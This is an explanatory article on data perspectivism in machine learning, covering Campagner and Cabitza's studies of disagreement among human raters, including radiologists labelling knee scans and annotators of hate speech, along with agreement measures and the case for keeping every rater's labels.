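# Andrea Campagner and data perspectivism in machine learning

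## Why would anyone doubt that each example has one correct label?

People who label examples for machine learning systems often disagree about the labels. The usual practice is to settle the disagreement, commonly by a vote, and train the system on the resulting label. Data perspectivism is the view that the disagreement should be recorded and used.

Andrea Campagner helped set out this view. Campagner's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a tenure-track assistant professorship in computer science at the University of Milano-Bicocca, held since November 2025, and a research post at Milan's Galeazzi Sant'Ambrogio hospital. Campagner's doctoral thesis, *Robust Learning Methods for Imprecise Data and Cautious Inference*, is partly about learning from imprecise data, whose values are only partly specified. Federico Cabitza, Campagner's main collaborator on the reliability of medical labels, including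 those of radiologists, co-supervised the thesis.

### What a vote throws away

Supervised learning is machine learning from examples with answers attached. Each example is a pair (x, y), where x describes the thing in question, say the text of a comment, and y is its label. A learning algorithm searches a set of candidate models for one whose answers h(x) match the labels well. Campagner's thesis gives the standard quantity to minimise:

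L(h) = (1/|S|) × Σ ℓ(y, h(x))

This is the average, over the training set S, of the loss ℓ, the penalty for answering h(x) when the label is y. Developers then score the finished model on labelled examples it has not seen. They therefore use labels both to train the model and to test it, and in both roles people call the labels the ground truth. The formula includes no test of whether y is correct, and each pair contains only one y.

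When several people label the same example, their answers have to be turned into a single target for the model. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021), a proposal that Campagner co-wrote, calls this step reduction. The usual method is a majority vote, which produces a gold standard with exactly one label per example.

Suppose five raters read a comment from an online forum, and three call it hateful while two don't. The dataset labels it "hateful", the same label it gives a second comment that all five found hateful. In training, a model gets the same penalty for answering "not hateful" on either comment, although two of the five raters gave that answer on the first. The dataset doesn't record how close the vote was or who dissented. That matters if the same people are outvoted every time. Perhaps those two know the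 forum's slang and the other three don't, but the data wouldn't show their disagreement even if they were outvoted a thousand times in a row.

In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) review 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and describe majority voting as standard practice. They argue that the majority label tends to reflect a Western, White and male perspective. In one experiment they cite, changing the composition of a "jury" of raters altered 14% of decisions about toxic comments. They are arguing for a position as well as surveying the literature, and most decisions in the experiment did not change. But moderation systems make so many decisions that 14% is still a large number.

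Majority voting works well when a right answer exists and raters usually find it. If five raters are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right 94% of the time. But on hard cases where each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority does worse than a single rater and is right only 32% of the time. If there is no single right answer, the calculation doesn't apply.

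### Measuring agreement

Dataset builders usually judge their labels by inter-rater agreement. Raw agreement is the share of examples on which two raters give the same label, averaged over all pairs when there are more than two raters. On the 3–2 comment, the five raters form ten pairs. Three pairs agree on the majority label and one on the minority label, so raw agreement is 40%, even though 60% of the raters chose the majority label.

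Raters will also agree sometimes by luck. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two raters from 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. If two raters agree on 82% of comments and each calls half of all comments hateful, chance would give 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. The raters achieved 64% of the possible agreement beyond chance. If each rater instead calls only one comment in ten hateful, expected agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and the same observed agreement gives a kappa of zero.

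Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it also works with many raters, missing labels and graded scales.

Agreement between raters can be low even where one might expect firm answers. Basile and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides and 0.29 for detecting ischemia (restricted blood flow) from recordings of brain activity.

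Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong, for example if they all misread an instruction in the same way. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) separates reliability (whether a measurement repeats) from validity (whether it captures the right thing).

### Three causes of disagreement

A kappa also carries no information about why raters disagree. At least three different things can be going on.

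A rater can make a mistake by skimming the comment or clicking the wrong button. In such cases there is a right answer, which the rater would probably accept on a second look, so it is fair to let the other raters outvote them.

The example can be ambiguous. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the phrase "Berlin decided", where Berlin could be labelled a location or an organisation, depending on a convention that the instructions may not include. It also describes a text containing a reclaimed slur, where a rater would need to know who wrote it. Clearer instructions help with the first and more context helps with the second. If neither is available, the split between raters is a fair description of the example. Campagner's thesis describes a related case, a photograph so unclear that the rater can only narrow the animal down to a horse, a pony or a zebra. In that case, one of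 the three labels is correct, but the rater can't tell which.

Raters may also reasonably judge by different standards. Two careful people with all the context may differ over a joke about a religion because one goes by the speaker's intention and the other by the effect on believers. More information won't resolve their disagreement, and "correcting" one of them means adopting the other's standard. Somebody has to decide whose judgement the system should reproduce. Taking a majority vote decides this by the number of raters on each side, usually without anyone having considered the question.

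Researchers categorize these problems differently. Harvey and colleagues list five sources (error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the rater's identity) and stress that problems that look alike in the finished labels can need different fixes. There is decent evidence that mistakes don't explain all disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement persisted as more ratings were collected, and noise alone could not explain it. In *ToxiREX* (2026), Schouten, Markov and Vossen had native speakers label Reddit comments in six languages and found that apparent disagreements often reflected defensible alternative readings.

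It is harder to say how much each cause contributes, partly because the answer depends on how error is defined. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) fitted statistical models of labelling error under two definitions. Errors came largely from ambiguity in the items when measured against one shared answer, but mainly from stable differences between raters when measured against each rater's own self-evaluation. More or better data would not remove those differences. An analyst therefore has to assume something about whether a shared answer exists before determining whether raters are confused or merely different.

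### Seven myths

The best-known attack on that assumption is by Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*. Lora Aroyo was then at VU University Amsterdam, and Chris Welty had moved to Google from IBM's Watson project. They had been collecting labels for medical relation extraction, the task of deciding what relation a sentence expresses between two terms, such as a drug and a disease. They name seven "myths" of human annotation:

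1. Every example has one correct interpretation.
2. Disagreement is bad.
3. Detailed guidelines help. (They found that stricter rules raise agreement without raising quality, because raters must make choices they don't believe in.)
4. One rater per example is enough.
5. Experts label better than lay people.
6. All examples are equal, so a murky one counts as much as a clear one.
7. Labels once collected stay valid for ever.

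Their main example against the first myth is a sentence reporting that patients with severe kidney failure who received gadolinium agents (used in medical imaging) show signs of a disease called nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some raters chose the relation "cause" and others chose "side effect". By definition, a cause is strictly sufficient for its effect, while a side effect is a condition that may arise from a drug. But neither experts nor non-experts could tell which of the two a sentence expressed. They conclude that the correct reading is a matter of opinion.

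The example doesn't fully support that conclusion. One could equally say that the labels draw a distinction that ordinary sentences don't express. The article concedes that "cause" arguably includes "side effect", in which case the raters never disagreed. The sentence is good evidence that forcing a single label can be a mistake, but weak evidence for the article's broader claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative".

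The case against the second myth is better. One sentence states that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus, and every rater marked the relation "treats". Raters disagreed about another sentence, which states that, with antibiotics in short supply, DDT was used in the Second World War to control the insects that carry typhus. On a deep reading, this implies that antibiotics treat typhus, since the shortage would not otherwise matter. On a shallow reading, there is no clear relation between the two terms. The disagreement reflects the ambiguity of the sentence, which makes it a poor training example. People following conventional practice would have blamed the instructions or the raters.

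### CrowdTruth and its evidence

CrowdTruth is their method for using that signal. Many workers label the same item, and each answer is recorded as a row of zeros and ones, with one position per possible label. Adding the rows gives a vector of counts. A label's score is the cosine between that vector and the label's unit vector, which equals the label's count divided by the square root of the sum of the squared counts. For the 3–2 comment, "hateful" scores 3/√13 = 0.83 and "not hateful" scores 2/√13 = 0.55. If the workers all agree, the label they chose scores 1 and the other scores 0. The highest score is the item's clarity, and unclear items count for less in training and testing.

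The method also scores workers. After setting aside the least clear sentences, it flags workers as low quality if they keep disagreeing with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker. This is meant to separate mistakes from ambiguity, and Aroyo and Welty report that it identifies poor workers with more than 90% effectiveness. It protects workers who share a minority view with others. A lone rater with an unusual but reasonable standard would still look much like a careless one.

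Their evidence on expertise is mixed. With 30 workers per sentence, the crowd's labels covered 91% of the experts' labels, while the experts agreed with one another on only 30% of sentences. Average accuracy was 81% for the crowd and 79% for the experts. The crowd leads only because of one of the twelve relations, "associated with", where it scored 87% and the experts 31%. Without that relation, the experts lead by about 84% to 80%.

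In *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, Dumitrache, Inel, Aroyo, Welty and colleagues (2018) ran a broader test on four tasks. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted labels that are right with the share of right labels that are accepted. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | CrowdTruth | Majority vote | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical relations in sentences | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
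| Events in tweets | 0.96 | 0.93 | none |
| Events in news sentences | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Keywords for sounds | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.45 |

The large gaps are in the last two tasks, where workers could write or select any number of answers. Few answers there reach half the votes, so majority voting was bound to miss most of them. The gain is modest on the two multiple-choice tasks. The evaluation also helped CrowdTruth, because the team reported its score at the best cut-off for each task and one author settled each case where the crowd and the experts disagreed. When the experts' labels were the standard, majority vote did essentially as well as CrowdTruth on the medical task.

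The design also relies on the assumption being challenged, because the team had to mark every label as simply right or wrong to compute F1. The authors acknowledge that this loses the ambiguity their scores were built to express. So the experiment shows that counting votes more finely recovers right answers that a majority vote misses, but it can't show that an example has more than one correct label.

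### Does agreement settle the matter?

These arguments all start from disagreement among raters. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) go further in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They argue that even undisputed labels depend on people's choices about where to look, what to record, which categories to offer and whom to ask, and that those choices could have been different.

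One of their examples is a widely used dataset of mushrooms, labelled edible or poisonous from a field guide. Its makers put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class without recording which ones. Another is a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types with 74% accuracy. When its developers merged the types into five, a newly trained model reached 92%. The better set of labels depends on which distinctions a mission planner needs for landing a rover, so neither set is the true one.

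A "constructed" ground truth need not be arbitrary. A poisonous mushroom will make people ill whatever its label, but the dataset's makers chose to file "unknown" mushrooms under "poisonous". The authors argue that reliability should be "situated", meaning claimed only for the contexts that a dataset's choices fit, and that researchers should build several ground truths for the same problem and compare results on each. They reject the objection that more data would solve the problem, because no amount of data removes the choices. They accept that extra ground truths require money and computing time, and weigh that against the consequences of overestimating a model and using it where it doesn't fit.

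## How reliable were expert labels when Campagner and Cabitza tested them?

In two works that Campagner did not co-write, Cabitza questioned whether a medical scan is easier to give a single correct label than a joke about religion. The scan might seem easier because a knee ligament either has a tear or doesn't.

In *A giant with feet of clay*, a 2017 preprint published in 2019, Cabitza, Ciucci and Rasoini argue that the medical records from which a model learns already contain the uncertainty that people hope machine learning will reduce. Patients forget or hide things, doctors round their measurements, and coding schemes force conditions without clear boundaries into sharp categories. In one study they cite, three professional coders with the same instructions all chose the same core concept only 33% of the time. In another, radiologists looking for leftover stone fragments on abdominal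 X-rays differed on 52% of the reports, and a radiologist rereading the same films reached a different conclusion 24% of the time.

A better reference test doesn't always help, because specialists may disagree about which test is the reference. Orthopedic surgeons may diagnose carpal tunnel syndrome, a compressed nerve at the wrist, by physical examination alone, while neurologists measure how well the nerve conducts. A model trained on one group's diagnoses learns that group's standard, and you can't tell from its accuracy score that another standard exists. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that not all such discrepancies should be treated as misclassification, since competent observers can classify the same thing differently. They advise developers to be wary of labels from only one or two physicians, and to ask raters how confident they are.

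For *The elephant in the record* (2019), Cabitza, Locoro and colleagues sent one electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to cardiologists across Italy, and 75 of them marked each of 39 features as present or absent. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.52, below the usual threshold of 0.8 for reliable data, even after the team dropped 24 cardiologists who had left too much of the form blank. In a second test, nine surgeons from one spine unit filled in a standard form for six operations. They knew each other and the form well, but their average agreement was also below 0.8.

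The team blames the ambiguity of medical conditions more than error. Its evidence is thin, mostly discussions with specialists, four of whom were co-authors. By the team's own count, more than 20% of the cardiologists were wrong on 10 of the 39 features.

### Thirteen radiologists

*The Elephant in the Machine* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2020) used a larger set of cases and an outside reference. Thirteen specialist radiologists in Italy each labelled 417 knee scans from MRNet, a public dataset from Stanford University. They marked each scan as normal or abnormal and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The study also included ten repeat images, five for each of two scans, to test whether a rater's confidence was steady. The total is therefore 427 images, which fits the published percentages.

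The radiologists matched MRNet's own labels 81% of the time on average. Their raw agreement with each other was 82%, and their alpha was 0.63. An alpha of 0.63 would count as "substantial" agreement on a popular scale from the 1970s, but Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, recommends discarding data that score below 0.67.

The 2023 version of the joint perspectivist proposal, published at the AI conference AAAI, gives alpha as 0.76 for this study. The original figure is the credible one, because with two labels and 82% raw agreement, alpha can't be higher than about 0.64.

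The more striking result concerns the votes. The paper gives the totals and the figures for large majorities, and subtracting the second from the first gives the figures for narrow majorities.

| Raters in the majority | Images | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 13 | 322 | 25 (8%) |
| 7 to 9 | 105 | 36 (34%) |
| All images | 427 | 61 (14%) |

A narrow majority was about four times as likely to be wrong as a large one. A dataset that keeps only the winning label doesn't show how narrow the majority was. Cabitza and Campagner call the full set of labels from all the raters the diamond standard, and they call the result of reducing those labels to one per case the gold standard. The error rates in this table are a good reason to keep the diamond standard, even if every scan has exactly one right answer.

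Agreement among a large majority of the specialists did not guarantee a correct label either. On 25 images, at least 10 of the 13 chose the label that was wrong according to MRNet.

### Shared errors

Thirteen votes should have done much better than this. If each rater is right 81% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only when at least seven of them err on the same image:

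P(wrong majority) = Σ C(13, k) × 0.19^k × 0.81^(13−k), for k from 7 to 13

This comes to about 0.5%, or two images in 427, but the study found 61. The chance that ten or more independent raters would be wrong about the same image is about 1 in 100,000, yet it happened 25 times.

The errors were therefore correlated, with many radiologists misreading the same scans. For example, if each radiologist were right 90% of the time on most scans but only 25% of the time on the hardest 14%, average accuracy would still be 81%, but the majority would be wrong on about 14% of scans, as in the study.

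The agreement figure supports the same conclusion. Two independent raters with 81% accuracy would agree on 0.81² + 0.19² = 69% of images, but these radiologists agreed on 82%. The two averages imply that a typical pair was right together on 72% of images, wrong together on 10% and split on 18%. About one agreement in eight was therefore on the wrong label. Shared mistakes account for part of the extra agreement, so someone who saw only the 82% might overestimate the quality of the labels.

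Adding raters does little to correct errors of this kind. The vote of all 13 matched MRNet on 86% of images, five percentage points better than the average radiologist working alone. Cabitza and Campagner also tried giving more weight to confident or accurate raters, but found no significant improvement over a plain majority vote. *The Elephant in the Machine* includes simulations in which a few raters produce very accurate labels, but it warns that these simulations assume the raters' errors are unrelated, which is rare in practice.

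### Where MRNet's labels came from

All these figures depend on MRNet's labels being correct. Bien, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2018) describe in *Deep-learning-assisted diagnosis for knee magnetic resonance imaging* how they extracted the labels by hand from the clinical reports of 1,370 knee examinations at Stanford from 2001 to 2012. For 120 of the examinations, they also took a majority vote of three specialist radiologists, who could see the original report, the patient's history and any follow-up scans. Bien and colleagues name the lack of confirmation from surgery as a main limitation.

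For those 120 examinations, the reports yielded 59 tears of the meniscus (a pad of cartilage in the knee), while the three specialists who took a second look found 65. The meniscus labels therefore differed for at least six examinations, or 5%. The totals for abnormal knees were 96 from the reports and 99 from the specialists.

A "wrong" majority in the Italian study thus usually means that at least seven radiologists disagreed with one hospital report, and sometimes the report may have been at fault. Faulty reports are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because if the reports had been wrong on 61 clear scans, the 13 radiologists should have been nearly unanimous against them. On 36 of the 61, no more than nine took the majority side, which suggests that many of these scans were hard to read.

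The reference also limits what the study can show about perspectivism. The study treats every departure from the reference label as an error and did not collect the radiologists' reasons, so it can't show that any dissenter held a valid alternative view. Some dissenters may have missed a tear, but others may have held such a view. Bien and colleagues counted a knee as abnormal for findings as varied as arthritis, bruising and excess fluid, and two careful radiologists could differ over how much wear or fluid is worth reporting.

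### A score for reliability

Cabitza and Campagner wanted a measure that would penalise agreement on the wrong label, and *The Elephant in the Machine* proposes the weighted reliability score, which has three steps.

The first step uses confidence to estimate whether a rater was guessing. Let c be the rater's stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The model assumes that the rater makes a real decision with probability c and otherwise picks a label at random. If a random pick would produce the observed label with probability p, then the probability that the label reflects a real decision is

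ĉ = c / (c + (1 − c) × p)

With a confidence of 0.8 and two equally likely labels, ĉ is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.89.

The second step gives each pair of raters a score for each image. The score is zero if they chose different labels. Otherwise it is the product of their two ĉ values, which is the probability that neither was guessing. In the example, this "genuine agreement" is 0.89 × 0.89 = 0.79. The radiologists' average over all pairs and images was 0.62, very close to their alpha.

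The third step brings in competence. If two raters have accuracies a and b and they agree on a yes-or-no question, the probability that they are right is

P(right) = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

For two raters with 81% accuracy this is 0.95, and multiplying it by 0.79 gives 0.75. Suppose ten of the 13 radiologists call a scan abnormal and three call it normal, all with a confidence of 0.8. Of the 78 pairs of radiologists, 45 agree on "abnormal" and 3 on "normal". The scan's score is 48/78 × 0.75 = 0.46, and the dataset's score is the average over all its scans.

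The result was 0.58 when the team calculated each radiologist's accuracy from MRNet's labels. It was 0.45 when they used the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing in which the chance of a right answer depends on the person's skill and the question's difficulty. With this model, agreement on a hard scan counts for less because the raters who agree are more likely to be wrong.

Unlike kappa and alpha, the score can be computed for a single scan, so a developer could use it to find scans with doubtful labels. It also avoids a problem with kappa, which can drop to zero when nearly every example has the same label. Across smaller groups drawn from the 13 radiologists, the score's correlation with the accuracy of the group's majority labels was 0.46, which makes it a rough guide to label quality.

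Its weak point is the third step, where the formula assumes that errors are independent. Under that assumption, about 5% of agreements between these radiologists would be on the wrong label, but the true share was about 12%. Using the true share would lower the score from 0.58 to roughly 0.54. The Rasch version is more conservative, but it requires an estimate of how difficult each scan is.

Confidence is also of doubtful use, because 57% of the wrong labels came with the highest levels of confidence, and confidence was only weakly linked to accuracy. *The Elephant in the Machine* treats this as a reason to measure both. That is fair, since a rater can make a real decision and still be wrong, but it means that catching confident mistakes depends mostly on the measure of competence.

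### Is a 98% accurate model really 83% accurate?

Unreliable labels also distort the scores of models tested against them. *The Elephant in the Machine* gives the example of a model that scores 98% against labels that are 85% accurate. According to the paper, the model's actual accuracy is 83% (0.98 × 0.85).

For yes-or-no labels, this is close to the worst case. Suppose 85 of 100 scans are labelled correctly and the model's answer differs from the label on two scans. If both of those scans are labelled correctly, the model is right on 83 of the 100. If both are labelled wrongly, it is right on 87. Its true accuracy is therefore between 83% and 87%, and the expected figure is 83.6% if the differences are unrelated to the label errors.

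The warning still holds after this correction, because the model's true accuracy is nowhere near 98% however the errors are distributed. The multiplication is much less reliable for models with lower scores. A model that scores 85% against the same labels would come out at 72%, but its true accuracy could be anything from 70% to 100%. It would be 100% if the model disagreed with the labels exactly where they were wrong. That is unlikely, because a model can learn a mistake that its raters make consistently.

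### Emotions in faces

*The unbearable (technical) unreliability of automated facial emotion recognition* (Cabitza, Campagner and Mattioli, 2022) examines the labelling of facial emotions, which can't be checked the way a surgeon could in principle check whether a knee has a tear. Companies sell systems that infer what people feel from their faces, and developers train these systems on pictures that human raters have labelled.

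The three first looked at how well other teams had documented their labels. Of 16 datasets, only six came with any measure of agreement. None reached 0.8, and four were below 0.67. The two with the highest agreement, at 0.78 and 0.76, consist of posed expressions, which are presumably easier to read than spontaneous ones.

They then ran their own test with 198 students in Milan. Each student saw 30 still pictures from a short video of an online class, in which a professor wakes a sleeping student and the others laugh. For each picture they rated seven emotions from 1 (absent) to 5 (very intense). About half of the students, chosen at random, watched the silent video first. In a second experiment, 51 other students watched the video and then rated 25 pictures, five of which came up twice. The alphas for some of the measures were:

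| Judgement | Different raters, no video | Different raters, video first | Same rater twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most intense emotion or emotions | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Enjoyment | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Surprise | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Sadness | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Anger | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

Agreement was significantly higher with context on six of the nine measures in the full study, but it never reached 0.67, let alone 0.8. Missing context therefore explained only a small part of the low agreement.

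The last column matters most for perspectivism. If raters differed because each had a settled way of reading faces, they would agree with themselves much more than with one another. The results for enjoyment and surprise show signs of this. But when picking the most intense emotion, students agreed with themselves (0.41) only slightly more than with other people (0.34). Much of that disagreement looks like indecision, and keeping every rater's label would preserve it along with any real differences in viewpoint. The comparison is rough because it involves different students and only five repeated pictures.

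Cabitza and colleagues conclude that one cannot speak of accuracy for this technology, because there is no reliable reference for counting errors. The experiment used one clip, five faces and students from two courses, so on its own it is a narrow basis for such a general claim. The survey of datasets gives the claim more support, as does the fact that the raters were guessing at feelings that nobody had asked the people in the video to report.

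The paper also claims that, by definition, no model can outperform its human reference. The 85% example above shows that this is wrong if "outperform" means being right more often, although a score against the human labels could never reveal that the model was better. As a remedy, the three recommend keeping all the labels and recording the raters' uncertainty, and they cite the perspectivist proposal that Campagner and Cabitza had already written with Basile.

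### The critique in 2026

In June 2026, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues returned to the medical argument, without Campagner, in an editorial titled *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*. They list unreliable labels as the first and perhaps most fundamental flaw in the field, ahead of badly chosen decision thresholds, unstable performance measures and a lack of testing at other hospitals. They cite the radiologist study but add no new data. Their new point is that developers are inconsistent in wanting realistic clinical data as input, with all its gaps and errors, while assuming that the labels attached to the same data are clean.

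Most of their remedies aim to make labels more accurate. They ask for several experts per case, suitable ways of combining the experts' answers, and autopsy diagnoses where available. They also want models that can learn from uncertain labels and from disagreement between raters, arguing that the same clinical state can legitimately receive different codes depending on context and expertise. Although an autopsy can correct a mistaken diagnosis, it can't decide between two legitimate codes, and the editorial doesn't explain how a developer can tell which kind of disagreement they have.

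## How did the medical critique become part of perspectivism?

Cabitza had argued that competent doctors can classify the same case differently without either being wrong, but in their experiments he and Campagner mostly counted dissent as error. Researchers at the University of Turin began studying disagreement through their work on hate speech, where they had no outside reference to check a label against. They suspected that people who disagree about an insult are often reporting different experiences of it. A joint proposal in 2021 combined the two lines of work.

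### Polarised tweets

Sohail Akhtar, then a doctoral student in Turin, worked with Valerio Basile and Viviana Patti on the idea that people with similar backgrounds judge hateful messages alike. If they do, a divided vote may come from two groups that each agree internally. In 2019 the three published the polarisation index, which measures this kind of division. *Perspective-aware Models for Hate Speech Detection towards Vulnerable Communities* (Akhtar, 2021) explains the index with worked examples.

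The index starts from the agreement within a set of raters. For a yes-or-no label, the examples in Akhtar's thesis amount to

a = ((yes votes − no votes) / all votes)²

so a unanimous set scores 1 and an evenly split set scores 0. (The general formula printed in the thesis has a stray "1 −" that would reverse this.) If a₁ and a₂ are the agreement within each of two groups, and a is the agreement among all the raters together, the index is

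P = (a₁ + a₂)/2 × (1 − a)

If three raters in one group all call a tweet hateful and three in the other all say it isn't, P is 1. If five of the six call it hateful and one doesn't, P is 0.31, which is a little worrying because the one who disagreed may have clicked the wrong button. If one group votes 2–1 for "hateful" and the other votes 2–1 against, P is only 0.11, even though the two majorities are opposed.

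In the 2019 study, the Turin group used the index to remove the most polarised tweets from the training data or give them less weight, and the resulting models detected hate speech better. The group's first remedy was therefore to reduce the influence of contested examples, which is nearly the opposite of perspectivism.

The group built a dataset of tweets about Brexit and immigration to check the index on raters whose backgrounds they knew. According to *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025), it contains 1,120 tweets, each labelled by three people who were Muslim or first- or second-generation immigrants to the UK and by three researchers with a Western background.

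Most datasets come without such information, so in *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection*, Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2020) tried every way of dividing the raters into two groups and kept the division with the highest average index. A majority vote within each group gave them two gold standards, and they trained a separate model on each. An "inclusive" classifier then flagged a tweet if either model did. The table gives F1 scores for detecting hateful tweets, averaged over five runs.

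| Dataset | Hateful tweets | Trained on overall majority | Group 1 | Group 2 | Inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism (English) | 810 of 6,361 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Racism (English) | 100 of 6,361 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Homophobia (Italian) | 224 of 1,859 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The inclusive classifier beat the ordinary one on all three datasets. On racism it found 61% of the hateful tweets instead of 19%, but the share of flagged tweets that were actually hateful fell from 85% to 53%. Any rule that flags a tweet when either of two models does will tend to find more hateful tweets and be right less often when it flags one, regardless of which groups the models represent. The experiment didn't include a fairer comparison, with the ordinary model set to a lower threshold for flagging tweets. The racism result also rests on few cases, since the test set, a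 fifth of the data, would contain only about 20 racist tweets.

It's doubtful that the search found groups with a shared outlook. Members of such a group should agree with one another more than raters in general do. On sexism, kappa was 0.58 among all raters, and 0.53 and 0.64 within the two groups. On racism, it was 0.23 among all raters, and 0.22 and 0.25 within the groups. Agreement rose in both groups only on homophobia, from 0.35 to about 0.40, and a search for the most polarised split could produce some of that rise by chance.

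Background may also do little to explain why annotators disagree. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which gender and education were poor predictors of disagreement about hate speech. Race mattered in one of them, but so did how much people used social media and whether they thought toxic content online was a problem.

### The end of the gold standard

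Basile (2020), in *It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know It*, turned these experiments into a general position. It consists of three propositions:

1. Labels that differ because opinions differ should count equally in building a ground truth.
2. Dataset makers should always publish every rater's labels.
3. Developers should test models of highly subjective phenomena against those separate labels, since a model that has learned several viewpoints gets no credit for them on a test with one answer per example.

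Basile applies the first proposition, that all the raters are correct, only where they differ in opinion, as they do about offensive language. Basile contrasts this with part-of-speech tagging (marking words as nouns, verbs and so on), where raters differ because they misread the rules or make mistakes.

Basile accompanied the argument with a simulation in which ten artificial raters, five from each of two backgrounds, labeled 1,000 items. One setting controlled how often the raters made mistakes, and another controlled how often an item's label depended on the rater's background. With majority labels, a classifier's accuracy fell as mistakes became more common, but this relationship weakened as more items depended on background. The relationship was much clearer when Basile trained and tested a separate classifier for each rater and averaged the ten scores.

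Basile takes this as evidence that all the raters' opinions matter. But the simulation assumes two legitimate viewpoints, each held by exactly half the raters. On an item that divides the two halves, the vote would be 5–5 without slips, so slips or a tie-break would decide the gold label. Majority labels were bound to do badly under those conditions, and the simulation can't show how often real raters split that way. The longer version (Basile, 2021) adds an experiment with real hate-speech data, in which clustering raters by their labels helped explain a model's decisions.

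### The Manifesto

The demand for separate labels soon had the support of a public campaign, the *Perspectivist Data Manifesto*. Basile is among the main proponents of this online appeal to AI researchers, which was already public when the joint proposal first appeared in September 2021. Its central recommendation is to create and distribute non-aggregated datasets, on the grounds that merging labels, or having raters talk until they agree, destroys personal opinion, nuance and knowledge that comes from raters' different cultural backgrounds.

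Basile and colleagues don't state in the joint proposal whether Campagner signed. They report what "the signatories" recommend without naming any of them, and call their own advice complementary.

Dataset makers have followed the recommendation only in part. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) found 103 datasets on the quality of arguments, 24 of which had separate labels. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, reports that more such datasets have appeared since 2024, after an earlier review found only a few with information about who the raters were. A user would need that information to tell a group's viewpoint from scattered dissent. In Turin, Madeddu, Frenda and colleagues built a perspectivist hate-speech dataset and encouraged raters to describe their own social background.

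### The joint proposal

Basile, Cabitza, Campagner and Michael Fell, a researcher who had worked in Turin, released the proposal as a preprint in 2021. A shorter version by Cabitza, Campagner and Basile appeared at AAAI in 2023. Both versions distinguish weak from strong perspectivism.

Weak perspectivism means collecting many judgements and merging them into one label per example. If ten of 13 radiologists call a knee scan abnormal, a weak perspectivist might label it "abnormal", but discard a scan on which the vote was 7–6. Choosing the label in a meeting also counts as weak perspectivism, provided that every expert can give an opinion before the group decides.

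Strong perspectivism means keeping all the labels when training or testing a model. For the knee scan, the simplest way is to put 13 copies in the training set, ten labelled "abnormal" and three "normal". If the three immigrant raters in the Brexit dataset call a tweet hateful and the three others don't, a majority vote is tied. A strong perspectivist would keep both judgements, so a model could learn to predict that immigrants are likely to find the tweet hateful even if others aren't.

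The preprint also placed tasks on a spectrum from subjective to objective. Basile had already described such a scale, with part-of-speech tagging towards the objective end and offensive language towards the subjective one. The joint proposal added the claim that perspectivism is useful across the whole scale, including for medical diagnosis.

That claim required a new reading of the medical results. The AAAI version cites the study of 13 radiologists, none of whom agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the images. Basile and colleagues conclude that the majority labels represented the raters poorly. In the original study, the same votes were evidence about accuracy. It's natural to want a panel judging insults to be representative, but it's less clear why a patient should want a diagnosis to represent the radiologists, unless the dissenters might be right. The case for keeping the dissenters'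 labels in medicine therefore depends more on what a doctor can learn about uncertainty from a close vote than on fairness to the outvoted.

The practical recommendations fit both fields fairly well. Raters should be able to choose several labels, or "none of these", and to object that the available labels are inadequate. They should differ in origin, culture and expertise. Researchers should record how confident raters were and how difficult they found each case. They should also report the number of raters, who they were, their pay and instructions, and how the labels were merged. Finally, they should test models on data from other settings, because a sharp drop in performance could mean that the models have learned the habits of an unrepresentative group of raters.

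For yes-or-no questions, Basile and colleagues suggest at least 12 raters, so that a majority can be statistically significant. With 12, a 10–2 vote would pass the usual 5% test for whether the raters were all guessing at random, but that wouldn't show that the ten are right.

The authors concede three drawbacks. Hiring several raters takes time and money, which may rule it out in medicine or for large datasets. Most learning algorithms expect one label per example, so developers may need special methods. Models are also harder to evaluate when no single set of answers counts as correct. Majority labels can sometimes serve as a benchmark, but not for strongly subjective tasks, where perspectivism is most useful.

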